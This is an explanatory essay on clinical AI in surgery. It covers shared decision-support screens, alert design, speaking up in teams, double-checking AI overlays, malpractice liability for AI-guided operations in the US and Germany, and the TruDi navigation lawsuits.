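If a surgeon trusts an overlay too much, or an anesthesiologist ignores a real warning, someone else in the room may notice. But under surgeon-first distribution, the rest of the team would not know what the software had advised. Seeing its output might help them catch more errors, but they might also interrupt too often or accept the same wrong output. The King's College group hopes AI will help staff speak up and fears it will confuse them about who is in charge. A simulation in Germany provides some evidence on both points.

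### A shared screen in a simulated emergency

In *How a Clinical Decision Support System Changed the Diagnosis Process*, Wolf, Grundgeiger and colleagues (2025) put 14 anesthesia teams through the same simulated emergency at a large teaching hospital. Each team of one anesthesiologist and one anesthesia nurse took over the care of a mannequin during a keyhole appendix operation. Two of the researchers' helpers played the surgical team.

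Two minutes into the scenario, the mannequin's heart rate rose and its oxygen level fell. The cause was malignant hyperthermia, a rare reaction to common anesthetic gases in people with a genetic defect. It can become life-threatening within minutes, but its early signs, such as a sharp rise in exhaled carbon dioxide, also fit other conditions. The team has to stop the gas, keep the patient asleep with a different drug, and give more oxygen and dantrolene, the drug that treats the reaction. The researchers measured the time from the first signs of trouble to the order for dantrolene.

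Seven randomly chosen teams could use Cassandra, a touchscreen in front of the drape between the anesthesia team and the surgeons. When someone typed or spoke a suspected diagnosis, the screen showed its symptoms in order of importance, along with the six most likely alternative diagnoses. Green boxes marked symptoms that were present, gray boxes marked those that were absent, and blue boxes marked those the team had to check themselves. Cassandra was a prototype, and a researcher in a control room updated the boxes to match the mannequin's condition.

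| Average | With the screen | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to ordering dantrolene | 545 seconds | 519 seconds |
| Nurses' workload score | 7.71 | 10.74 |
| Anesthesiologists' workload score | 9.86 | 11.45 |

The workload scores come from a standard questionnaire about effort, frustration and similar burdens, and lower scores mean a lighter workload. Only the difference between the nurses was statistically significant.

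Videos of the sessions suggest that the nurses found the work easier with the screen because they could follow the diagnosis and take part in it. In teams without the screen, anesthesiologists often worked out the diagnosis silently or while talking to a senior physician by phone. The nurse heard only one side of the call and usually gave an opinion only when asked. With the screen, the anesthesiologist and nurse went through the symptoms together, pointing at the boxes as they talked. In one team, the anesthesiologist was busy preparing an infusion, so the nurse typed in the suspected diagnosis, read out the symptoms and confirmed the fast heartbeat.

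Another anesthesiologist hesitated between malignant hyperthermia and sepsis, a dangerous response to infection. The nurse wanted to act, so counted the green boxes aloud and compared the total with those for the other diagnoses. The anesthesiologist then committed to malignant hyperthermia.

Anesthesiologists led the conversation in both groups, and nurses who used the screen to argue for a diagnosis tended to present the evidence and leave the conclusion to the physician. This is evidence against the King's College group's fear about authority, at least in two-person teams whose roles are already settled.

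Cassandra also showed which symptoms supported each diagnosis, so the nurses could cite those symptoms when they disagreed with a doctor. A red zone on a surgical video marks an area as unsafe without showing why. A scrub nurse could point to it but could not use it to explain why the surgeon should stop, so an overlay may embolden staff less than Cassandra did.

The screen also had drawbacks. Teams that used it asked the surgical team fewer questions, and they called the senior physician and began preventive action later. Teams without it often turned off the anesthetic gas as soon as they suspected malignant hyperthermia, while teams with it tried to reach a diagnosis first. Wolf and colleagues suggest that the display should list beside the symptoms some low-risk actions that may help, such as switching to another anesthetic.

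The teams that called the senior physician later may not have missed much advice. In five of six teams without the screen, the anesthesiologist had decided before the call, and the call did not change the decision. Calling later could still delay the arrival of extra staff. Losing contact with the surgeons seems more serious, because they may know about bleeding or a change in gas pressure that the anesthesia team can't see. A screen shared only by the anesthesia team can bring its members together while isolating them from the surgeons. One remedy would be to list "Ask the surgeon about bleeding" among the items still to check.

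### What seven teams per group can show

Although the average times were similar, the screen may still have affected speed. Times varied so much between teams that the results are compatible with anything from a saving of about four minutes to a delay of about five. With seven teams per group and this much variation, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was more than about six minutes. It would probably have missed a two-minute delay, which could matter in malignant hyperthermia.

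The evidence on nurses' workload is stronger but still uncertain. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 5.7 points. The researchers also tested the anesthesiologists' scores, and after a standard correction for two comparisons, the nurses' result would just miss the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Times varied less among the teams with the screen (standard deviation 173 seconds, versus 284), and all of those teams ordered a blood test that some other teams skipped. Wolf and colleagues infer that the screen made teams work more alike. That could help patients by preventing the slowest diagnoses, but the difference in variation may be due to chance.

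The evidence for the three drawbacks comes from watching and discussing the videos, and the researchers did not time them. One nurse persuaded a hesitant anesthesiologist by counting boxes, which shows that this can happen, but the sample is too small to show how often it would happen in a hospital.

A larger problem is that the researchers gave Cassandra the right answers. The person updating the boxes followed the mannequin's condition, and the diagnosis that teams suspected early was correct, so the experiment can't show what happens when the screen is wrong. A nurse might count misleading green boxes just as persuasively and spread one person's automation bias to the rest of the team. A diagnosis could also have more green boxes because it has more symptoms that are easy to detect.

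### Alerts on the leader's tablet or on the wall

There is more research from trauma care on whether to alert one leader or show everyone the same screen. *Designing Interactive Alerts to Improve Recognition of Critical Events in Medical Emergencies* (Mastrianni, Sarcevic and colleagues, 2021) describes adding alerts about unrecorded vital signs to a digital checklist, which the surgical leader uses on a tablet at an American children's trauma center. Teams documented more vital signs with the alerts, but the alerts were of little use when the leader paid less attention to the tablet or put it down.

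*Pop-Up Alerts are the Bane of My Existence* reports interviews with 11 trauma team leaders about four possible alert designs for the tablet. Five liked a banner across the top because it did not get in the way, but three worried that they would overlook it. Three feared that they would not open a separate page of alerts until the resuscitation was over. Pop-ups divided the leaders most because interrupting them made the alerts both noticeable and annoying. One leader wanted an alert to stay on the screen long enough to read its reasons to the team. If the tablet is the only display, the rest of the team will also miss any alert that the leader overlooks.

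Leadership at this center is also shared between a surgeon and an emergency physician. *Alerts as Coordination Mechanisms*, by Mastrianni, Almengor and Sarcevic, reports interviews with 12 clinicians who had led such teams. The clinicians thought of alerts partly as a way to coordinate. An alert that reaches only one of two leaders can leave them working from different plans, and the same can happen to the surgeon and the anesthesiologist during an operation.

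The people in a position to act can also change during an emergency. Mastrianni, Kmetz-Cutrone and colleagues (2025) identified such shifts in *Beyond Decision Making*, using 27 interviews and videos of 12 resuscitations. A display that shows information strictly by job title may therefore work better at the start of an emergency than midway through.

Kusunoki and colleagues preferred a common display in their trauma project for practical reasons. Separate displays would have required at least eight screens in a crowded room. Team members also often arrive late, and whoever covers for a missing colleague would have to find that person's information on another screen. Surgical teams have a similar problem when someone covers for a nurse on a break.

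The researchers had each participant sketch an ideal display before the group designed one together, to keep senior doctors from dominating the design. Participants also ranked the features individually. The researchers compared the sketches with the group's design and found that no role had given up more than three features.

Their tests also suggest what a shared screen should show. Early versions listed the steps of the examination and marked each one as the team finished it. Clinicians found this less useful than seeing the patient's current condition, because a patient can deteriorate after a step is marked as finished. For the gallbladder operation, "two structures visible, back wall not yet clear" would likewise be more useful to the team than "dissection: step 3 of 5".

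*The Impact of a Displayed Checklist on Simulated Pediatric Trauma Resuscitations* (2021) describes an experiment with an ordinary checklist. In 131 simulated cases, teams were randomly assigned no checklist, a handheld one, or one displayed where the whole team could see it. Teams with the displayed checklist did better at examining the pelvis, examining the legs and covering the patient, and they were no slower. But two of these three improvements barely reached statistical significance, and the first and most urgent part of the examination did not clearly improve.

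*Trauma resuscitation errors and computer-assisted decision support* (FitzGerald, Cameron and Mackenzie, 2011) describes a randomized trial of a large display with vital signs, diagnoses and prompts for action. According to Wolf and colleagues, the display reduced errors, and the researchers suspected that shared awareness was part of the reason. The display gave teams both new prompts and a common view, so it is unclear from the trial how much the common view contributed.

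Recommendations on a shared screen raise a further difficulty, because a leader who disagrees with one would have to refuse it in front of the team. One leader in the tablet interviews wanted an alert to read "provide blood" instead of "increased risk of needing blood". In the experiment in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), 35 medical providers made correct decisions more often with AI information and recommendations than without AI. But recommendations involved a trade-off between accuracy and time, and the providers were sharply divided over them.

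A hospital can show the whole team part of the AI's output and tailor the rest to each role. *Evidence-based usability design principles for medication alerting systems* recommends that all clinicians see the same main elements of an alert, with further details suited to their expertise and responsibilities. In surgery, everyone could see that the software's output about a structure conflicts with the surgeon's judgment, while only the surgeon and assistant see the outlines.

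Equipment can also determine who sees an alert. *Design and Implementation of a Real-time Monitoring Platform for Optimal Sepsis Care* describes an emergency department's sepsis alerts, which went only to doctors and advanced practitioners. The designers wanted to include bedside nurses, but the nurses did not carry pagers.

### Getting people to say what they see

A nurse who sees a red zone may still keep quiet. *Speaking Up About Patient Safety, Withholding Voice and Safety Climate* surveyed 771 healthcare trainees with clinical experience in Colombia, Mexico and Spain. In the previous month, 88.3% had been concerned about a patient's safety, and 68.9% had kept a colleague from making a mistake. But over a third had said nothing when they saw a risk, so some trainees evidently spoke up at times and kept quiet at others.

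Hospitals have tried to change this through training, with mixed results. *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, a literature review, includes two studies in which interns and residents spoke up more after training, and three in which more participants said they felt able to. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* describes two workshops that gave anesthesiologists tools for speaking up and tested them in simulations. Pian-Smith and colleagues found an improvement, but Raemer and colleagues found no significant change. Pian-Smith's group had told participants they would have chances to practice speaking up, yet participants still did so less than the researchers had expected.

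In both experiments, the anesthesiologists were less likely to speak up to a circulating nurse. Rank alone doesn't explain this, since the nurse is not their superior. They may have seen little point in raising a medical concern with someone whose role they undervalued.

A randomized trial in Switzerland by Stutz and colleagues compared simulation training with a video for 85 operating-room staff. The training was about hygiene, but the researchers also measured psychological safety, the feeling that one can speak without being humiliated or punished. *Influences of Infection Prevention and Control Practices for Transmissible Infections* reports that neither method improved it significantly, although the simulation group said they were more willing to speak up. Saying so is weaker evidence than actually objecting to a senior surgeon. *‘If You Don't Speak Up, It Will Eat You Up’* notes that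 it is still hard to get people to speak up, despite many attempts, and suggests that the meaning of speaking up may be unsettled.

Giving people a set time to speak may work better than asking them to be braver. *Feeling better informed and more confident to speak up* evaluated a structured briefing during operations, similar to the StOP? protocol. Scrub technicians, anesthesia staff and circulating staff rated speaking up as easier after hospitals introduced the briefing. Residents gave high ratings throughout. Average scores were already between 5.8 and 6.3 out of 7, which left little room for improvement. The study compared two periods, so other changes in the hospitals could also explain the higher ratings.

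Anesthesia and circulating staff also found it harder to speak up in more difficult operations, when an objection may matter most. The briefing's benefit did not clearly depend on difficulty, so it may help in those operations without making it as easy to speak up as in simpler ones.

An alert can support a junior person's concern. In *Views and Uses of Sepsis Digital Alerts in National Health Service Trusts*, one staff member in England said that an alert would help junior colleagues ask for help because "they cannot ignore it". The nurse used Cassandra's green boxes in a similar way. But when an alert that is hard to ignore is false, it can mislead a junior doctor and then a senior one.

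### Two people checking one overlay

A hospital could let a surgeon follow an overlay only if a second surgeon also accepts it. In the gallbladder experiment that STITCHES summarized, surgeons accepted 60.6% of wrong overlays and 76.9% of correct ones. If the two surgeons judge independently, both would accept a wrong overlay 37% of the time (0.606 × 0.606), compared with 61% for one surgeon. But at least one of them would reject a correct overlay 41% of the time (1 − 0.769 × 0.769), compared with 23% for one surgeon.

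The table applies these rates to an AI that is wrong in 20 of every 1,000 overlays.

| | One surgeon | Two independent surgeons |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong overlays accepted | 12 | 7 |
| Correct overlays rejected | 226 | 400 |

The second surgeon prevents about 5 more errors but causes about 174 more rejections of good advice, or roughly 36 for each extra error prevented. That could be worthwhile if a rejection means looking again for ten seconds and the error would have been a cut bile duct. It would not be if every rejection meant abandoning the overlay, because the surgeon would lose two-fifths of the correct guidance. When the second person objects, the surgeon should therefore look again and then make the decision.

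Counting only the wrong overlays that get through would make almost any second checker look useful. Someone who objected to half of all overlays at random would reduce the acceptance of wrong ones from 61% to 30%, which is better than the second surgeon achieves, but they would also block 62% of the correct ones. To find out whether its assistants or nurses are good checkers, a hospital has to measure both rates for them, because the surgeons' figures may not apply.

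The calculation also assumes that the two surgeons make mistakes independently, which is doubtful because some wrong overlays are more convincing than others. Suppose half of the wrong overlays fool 30% of surgeons and the other half fool 91%. A single surgeon would accept about 61% of them. Two surgeons would both accept 9% of the less convincing overlays and 83% of the more convincing ones, an average of 46%. The benefit of adding the second surgeon would be more than a third smaller than calculated, even if the two never spoke.

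Seeing the same overlay makes the two surgeons' judgments even less independent. Without it, one might misread the main bile duct while the other recognizes it, but a green patch over that duct could lead both to make the same mistake. They also share a camera view, which the operating surgeon may have arranged to fit a mistaken idea of the anatomy.

Seeing the surgeon's choice has a similar effect. An assistant who watches an experienced surgeon place a clip applier around a duct has some reason to think it is the right duct. The assistant can sensibly take that into account, but their agreement then partly repeats the surgeon's judgment. Disagreeing is also more awkward once the surgeon has committed to a choice in front of the team. If the assistant always went along with the surgeon, the pair would accept 61% of wrong overlays, the same share as the surgeon alone.

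To keep more of the benefit, the assistant could name the duct from the unmarked picture, and the surgeon could then do the same before the software's overlay comes on. If any two of the assistant, surgeon and software disagreed, the team would have a reason to look again. The assistant would still share the surgeon's camera view, so it would help to ask for another angle before naming the duct.

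A checker who has different information can add more than a second person looking at the same image. *Detecting sepsis* found that nurses suspected infection earlier than physicians in patients later transferred to intensive care, and suggests that nurses noticed subtle changes because they spent more time at the bedside. In the operating room, an anesthesiologist who sees unexplained blood loss can question the surgeon's account of the operation without judging the overlay.

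### A rule for disagreement

Showing the output to more people will produce more disagreements, and a team should decide before the operation how to handle them. A workable rule would let anyone call a pause while leaving the final decision with the person responsible for that part of the patient's care.

Anyone in the room, including a trainee or circulating nurse, could call the pause by saying what they see, such as "There's red under the clip." They would not need to be certain or to propose an alternative. The surgeon would also ask for objections at a fixed point before each irreversible step. In a gallbladder removal, that would be once before clipping the duct and again before clipping the artery. Asking for agreement on every color change would be unworkable if people rejected correct overlays as often as they did in the laboratory.

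The surgeon would hold the instruments still if that was safe, look at the place in question and give an answer the others can check, such as "That's the artery, and you can see it running onto the gallbladder," rather than just "It's fine." During active bleeding, the surgeon could say "Not now" and return to the concern once the bleeding was under control.

If the objector still disagreed before an irreversible step, the surgeon would have to seek one more piece of evidence, such as an X-ray of the bile ducts or another surgeon's opinion. The hospital should also name a senior colleague whom anyone in the room may call. *Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway* explains that nursing staff elsewhere in a hospital need a way to take concerns to someone else when they can't reach the responsible doctor or think the doctor's orders are unsafe. In the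 operating room, the doctor is within reach, but a nurse may still need someone else to call.

The surgeon would then decide questions of anatomy, and the anesthesiologist could still order a stop if the patient became unstable. *Non-technical skills and teamwork in trauma* describes a similar division in emergency surgery, where the surgeon controls the technical work but shares decisions about how the operation proceeds. It recommends that the anesthesiologist lead at critical moments such as a cardiac arrest.

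The software would automatically save what it displayed and when. The circulating nurse would add a line with the concern, the surgeon's answer and what the structure turned out to be. The record should include the surgeon's reason for rejecting the AI's advice, as well as objections that proved mistaken, because without those the hospital couldn't calculate how often its checkers were right. *Evidence-based usability design principles* recommends showing nurses and pharmacists why a doctor overrode a drug alert, and mentions systems in which nobody sees the explanation. If the surgeon answers aloud, the team hears the reason in time to respond.

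A hospital could try the rule in simulation before using it on patients. Some cases should include a zone that the AI wrongly marks green, which the assistant ought to challenge, and others a zone that it wrongly marks red, which the surgeon ought to override. If surgeons gave way to every red patch that a colleague pointed out, the team would have replaced the surgeon's fallible judgment with the AI's fallible output.

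## Who is answerable when an operation guided by AI goes wrong?

A record of who objected and what the surgeon answered could become evidence in a lawsuit. Suppose a surgeon cuts the main bile duct while removing a gallbladder, and software is coloring the video at the time. The patient needs another operation and wants compensation. In the United States and Germany, the patient usually has to show that somebody was at fault or that a product was defective.

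Courts have rarely ruled on surgical AI, so lawyers have to reason from older rules. Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues do this in *Risk and Liability in the Deployment of AI Systems for Surgery*, a November 2025 white paper for the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES). The paper covers how liability might fall on clinicians, hospitals and developers.

### Whom the patient can sue

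The most familiar claim is a negligence claim against the surgeon. The patient must prove that the surgeon fell below the standard of care, which is the skill and care of a reasonably competent surgeon in similar circumstances, and that this caused the injury. A bad result alone doesn't prove negligence. A surgeon who follows bad advice from software can be negligent if a reasonably prudent surgeon would have recognized the mistake. According to Hashimoto and colleagues, courts have held doctors liable for relying on faulty guidelines or diagnostic software because they expect doctors to verify critical information themselves.

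Operating without AI could also become negligent. *Surgery is Thinking*, an article on surgeons' reasoning, suggests that misreading the anatomy around the bile duct may breach the standard of care if AI that could have helped was available and a reasonable surgeon would have used it. No trial has yet shown that AI overlays prevent bile duct injuries, so a patient today would struggle to prove that a reasonable surgeon would have used them.

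A surgeon may also have to pay for other people's mistakes. In *McConnell v. Williams* (1949), an intern harmed a newborn's eyes with silver nitrate solution in the delivery room. Pennsylvania's highest court held that the obstetrician could be liable and compared a surgeon in the operating room to the captain of a ship, who is in charge of everyone on board. Charitable hospitals in Pennsylvania were then immune from such lawsuits, so without this "captain of the ship" doctrine the family might have had only the intern to sue.

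The doctrine lost ground as states removed that immunity and hospitals became answerable for their employees. The Texas Supreme Court rejected it in *Sparger v. Worley Hospital* (1977), a case about a sponge left in a patient after nurses miscounted. In Texas, a surgeon answers for a hospital nurse's mistake only if the surgeon had the right to control the details of the task that went wrong. Courts in many other states have also moved away from the doctrine, though Colorado's have kept it.

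*Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes focus groups in which 11 surgeons from the European Union and seven from the United States accepted that they remain responsible when they use AI, but were uncertain about the manufacturer's liability. Their sense of professional duty doesn't make them legally liable for everything that happens in the operating room.

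The hospital answers for its employees' negligence and has duties of its own. Hashimoto and colleagues expect the hospital to check that an AI system suits its patients, install updates, monitor the system's performance, and withdraw it if it performs badly. A hospital that left a known fault uncorrected for months could be liable even if everyone in the operating room had acted reasonably.

The manufacturer can be liable for a defective design, inadequate testing or a failure to warn. For example, a manufacturer that tested its colored zones only on mildly inflamed gallbladders would have to tell surgeons so. Manufacturers' contracts with hospitals sometimes disclaim liability or require the hospital to cover the manufacturer's losses. Such a clause can determine which of them finally pays, but it doesn't bind the patient, who never signed it.

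German patients also have to prove a duty, a breach and a causal link, but different people judge the evidence. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that an American jury of laypeople chooses between experts hired by the two sides. A German court appoints an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides the case.

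Germany's civil code also helps patients with proof by presuming an error when the harm came from a risk that the provider could fully control. Courts have applied this rule to faulty equipment. A wrong color on a video might or might not count as such a risk, since the software can fail on unusual anatomy even when it is working properly. A European Union directive will help patients with claims against manufacturers for products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence.

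### Four versions of the same operation

In the gallbladder example, if the overlay's green zone is right and the surgeon follows it, the patient recovers and has no claim, even if the surgeon never checked the anatomy. *Surgery is Thinking* argues that reliance on AI has to be reasonable whether or not the decision proves correct. A hospital could apply that principle by reviewing recordings of uneventful operations, which would never reach a court.

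If the green zone covers the main bile duct and the surgeon cuts there, the patient could sue the surgeon, the hospital and the manufacturer together. The surgeon's best defense would be that a competent colleague would have made the same mistake. The experiment in which surgeons accepted 60.6% of wrong overlays offers some support, though it used still frames. But the surgeon would be in serious difficulty if they hadn't achieved the Critical View of Safety, because that check doesn't depend on the software. Hashimoto and colleagues describe how failures by the developer, the hospital and the surgeon can coincide to cause a bile duct injury, in which case all three may share liability.

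The surgeon is most exposed to blame after rejecting a correct warning. Suppose the overlay shows red over the main bile duct, but the surgeon is convinced this is the gallbladder's duct and cuts it. The manufacturer can say that its product worked. The surgeon might answer that the software had shown red over safe tissue in most earlier operations. If the records confirmed this, rejecting the warning would look more reasonable, and the patient could ask why the manufacturer and the hospital had tolerated so many false warnings.

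A surgeon who rejects wrong advice and leaves the duct intact has done what the hospital wants, and risks a lawsuit only if the alternative causes complications of its own. In the earlier example, the co-pilot rated continuing the dissection at 93% and removing part of the gallbladder at 90%. If the surgeon chooses partial removal and the patient develops a bile leak, the patient's lawyer can argue that the surgeon rejected the higher-rated option. The 93% may have been far too optimistic for this patient, but nobody can repeat the operation to find out.

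### How jurors judge a doctor who overrides AI

Experiments with hypothetical lawsuits suggest that doctors are more likely to be held liable if they reject correct advice from an AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues presented such lawsuits to more than 1,300 members of the public. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when the description didn't mention AI, 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

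Information about the AI's errors helped the radiologist. When the AI had also missed the bleed, some participants learned its false omission rate, the proportion of its negative results that are wrong. A third of them sided with the patient, compared with half of those who didn't learn it. A surgeon who had ignored a red zone would therefore want the jury to know how often red zones are wrong. A hospital can supply that number only if it has recorded those errors.

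Whether a radiologist reads a scan before seeing the AI's result also matters. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors judged a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. If the two groups were about equal in size, the true difference could plausibly be 11 to 33 percentage points.

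The radiologist made the same error and the patient suffered the same harm in both versions, so the jurors apparently gave credit for a careful procedure. A surgeon who names the duct before the overlay comes on might receive similar credit. But in the mammography experiment, forming an opinion first did little to stop radiologists from following wrong advice, so the practice may protect doctors in court more than it protects patients.

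Both lawsuits involved a doctor who missed something. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) instead varied whether the AI recommended standard treatment and whether the doctor accepted the recommendation, in a survey of 2,000 US adults. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians.

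Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after her doctor gave either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table rearranges the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
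|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for the German physicians' rating of an accepted nonstandard dose, an evident misprint. Its confidence intervals fit 6.07.)

Among the US adults, a matching AI recommendation raised the rating by 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29. The AI's recommendation therefore mattered at least as much as following ordinary practice. Among German physicians, a matching recommendation had the largest effect when the dose was nonstandard, adding 0.76 points. If court-appointed experts think the same way, a German doctor may find it easier to justify unusual treatment that an AI recommended.

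Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that all three groups consider accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice equally reasonable. For the physicians, this is less certain than it sounds. The data are compatible with an advantage of up to 0.67 points for accepting the advice, nearly as large as the 0.72-point gap that the researchers treat as real for standard advice.

Every average was above the midpoint of the scale, so participants leaned toward calling even the least popular decision reasonable. They also read a short text about a drug dose, without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating. A surgeon who cuts the wrong duct has made a more visible mistake than a doctor who chooses the wrong dose, and had less time to think. Still, these experiments all suggest that doctors who agree with the AI are safer in court, which gives a surgeon a reason to follow it even when in doubt.

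### Does sending options to the surgeon first clarify liability?

*Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* claims that surgeon-first distribution clarifies liability, and this is partly right. The arrangement identifies who made the decision and protects the rest of the team, since a patient can hardly blame a nurse for not questioning options the nurse never saw.

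Knowing who made the decision doesn't settle who was at fault. A court would still have to ask whether a reasonable surgeon would have noticed the error, whether the developer had tested the software properly, and whether the hospital had installed the latest update. It would have to ask the same questions if the whole team had seen the screen.

Surgeon-first distribution could even widen the surgeon's liability. Under the Texas rule, it matters whether the surgeon had the right to control the details of a nurse's task. If staff act only on instructions that follow the surgeon's choice, a patient's lawyer has a better argument that the surgeon had that control. The hospital could also face a claim for withholding an option from an anesthesiologist who would have objected to it.

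In practice, the arrangement mostly makes it easier to blame the surgeon, which is unfair if the surgeon could not realistically have caught the error. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the person nearest to a partly automated system absorbs the blame and so protects the technology. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) warn in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* that doctors could be held liable for errors over which they had limited control.

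*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) describes a junior doctor in a busy emergency department. Her department tells her to use an AI system that she believes is more accurate than the average heart specialist. The system gives a 76% probability to a diagnosis that fits the patient's symptoms, and she starts treatment for it. The patient has a rarer condition that makes the treatment dangerous. Under ordinary negligence rules, she is at fault if an emergency specialist would have decided correctly, even though her working conditions made the mistake likely.

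A senior surgeon has more ways to avoid this problem, such as turning the overlay off, asking for an X-ray of the bile ducts or calling a colleague. The law also excuses an error that a reasonable surgeon would have made. But judges and jurors know how the operation ended, which can make the error look easier to spot than it was.

Surveys of the public differ on whom people blame when robotic surgery goes wrong. *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* cites one with more than 10,900 responses, in which people blamed the surgeon for harm by a fully autonomous robot even when the surgeon had no part in the decision. In a smaller survey reported in *Robotic surgery*, 61.8% would blame the manufacturer for a robot's malfunction, but the question specified that the malfunction was outside the doctor's control, which made the manufacturer the obvious answer.

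Under a fairer division of responsibility, surgeons would answer for checks they can carry out themselves, such as the Critical View of Safety. The developer and the hospital would answer for software errors that get past a surgeon who has done those checks properly. To apply that rule, courts would need evidence of which errors competent surgeons can catch, and simulations with planted errors could provide it.

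### Compensation without fault

Holm and colleagues propose compensating patients without deciding who was to blame, which would avoid much of this dispute. They discuss only AI that advises doctors, not robots that act by themselves. New Zealand has had a public compensation scheme for injuries since 1974. From 1992 until a reform in 2005, patients had to show a medical error.

The scheme now covers treatment injuries that were not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of the treatment, given the patient's health at the time. The patient files a claim, staff at the Accident Compensation Corporation gather the evidence, and the patient can appeal the decision. Workers' levies and general taxes pay for the scheme. In exchange, patients give up the right to sue for damages.

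A patient with a cut bile duct would probably qualify, since gallbladder surgery doesn't ordinarily injure that duct. The patient would not have to find out whether the surgeon misread the anatomy, the software colored it wrongly, or the hospital missed an update. Staff would also have less reason to hide what they saw on the screen.

The usual objection to no-fault compensation is cost, because more patients qualify, and New Zealand's 2005 reform did increase spending on medical injuries. Officials must still decide which injuries count as unexpected and how serious an injury must be to qualify. Critics also argue that doctors and hospitals will take less care if nobody can sue them. The same concern applies to AI developers, because if a public fund pays for every injury, the company that sold a flawed model loses little unless the fund can recover its costs or a regulator intervenes. A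 no-fault scheme would therefore need to investigate each serious injury separately from the compensation claim, so that any fault can be corrected before it harms another patient.

### If a nurse sees a warning and stays silent

Suppose the scrub nurse notices red under the surgeon's clip and says nothing, and the surgeon cuts the main bile duct. The nurse owed the patient a duty of care before the red appeared, but seeing it may change what that duty requires, because a court would ask what a reasonable nurse would have done with the information.

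American courts have faced a similar question without AI. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), a young man lost part of his leg after a doctor applied a cast that restricted his circulation. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the hospital, holding that a jury could expect the nurses to recognize the danger, tell the doctor, and go to the hospital's authorities if the doctor did nothing.

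The scrub nurse has a better defense than the nurses in that case. Those nurses had days to act on signs that nurses learn to recognize, whereas telling one duct from another is the surgeon's job, and the surgeon could see the same red patch. The patient would also have to show that the surgeon would have stopped if the nurse had spoken up. The nurse's position would be weaker if the hospital had trained staff to call a pause whenever they saw red under a clip, since a court could treat that training as evidence of what a reasonable nurse should do. Under German law, staff can generally rely on a doctor's instructions but are expected to object to an obvious mistake.

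*Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare* reports that some clinicians feared being sued for failing to act on a computer's risk estimate, or for acting too slowly. One thought that being the only person with access would be "a major liability", and that sharing it with a team would reduce the risk. Sharing access doesn't necessarily protect anyone, because a court can find several people negligent for the same injury. Nurses with the same fear might call out every red patch or avoid looking at the screen. A hospital could reduce that fear by telling them which warnings they must act on and by promising to cover any claim against them, which it would usually have to pay as their employer anyway.

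### The sinus-navigation lawsuits

The best-known claims about AI in the operating room concern the TruDi navigation system. Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters investigation, compares reports to the FDA before and after the device's maker added machine learning in 2021. In about three years on the market without AI, the device had seven reported malfunctions and one reported injury. The 100 or more unconfirmed reports mentioned earlier all came after the change, and according to them, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025.

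These numbers can't show that the AI made the device more dangerous. Reuters gives no count of operations in either period, so the rise could partly reflect wider use. The FDA also sometimes gets several reports about one incident. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, says the reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong.

Two patients who had strokes are suing in Texas. Erin Ralph alleges that TruDi misled her surgeon about the position of his instruments in June 2022 and that he injured a carotid artery. Donna Fernihough alleges a similar injury in May 2023, during an operation by the same surgeon. She also alleges that Acclarent, the company then selling TruDi, aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it to TruDi. Acclarent denies the allegations in both cases, and Reuters could not verify them. Both cases were still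 in progress in February 2026.

Even if the display was wrong, a court would have to establish which part of the system failed. According to Acclarent, the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points. Most of the reported errors were in the location of the instruments. A tracking fault could cause such an error even if the AI worked correctly, although Fernihough's lawsuit alleges that the AI made the whole system less reliable.

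FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) confirms that the display could show the tip of certain curettes, which are scraping instruments, in the wrong place. The agency attributed this to a software design change, and Acclarent told customers to stop using those curettes with the system until they had installed a new version. The notice does not mention AI. Both Texas patients had a procedure in which the surgeon widens the sinus opening with a balloon, so the recall doesn't establish what happened to them. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0420-2026* (2025) reproduces the notice of another recall over accuracy, which involved combinations of an adapter and a patient tracker. That notice also doesn't indicate that AI was the cause.

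The lawsuits also raise the question of who counts as the manufacturer. Acclarent says it distributed TruDi but did not design or make it. The FDA's 2023 notice lists the company under "Recalling Firm/Manufacturer", a heading that could cover either a distributor or a manufacturer.

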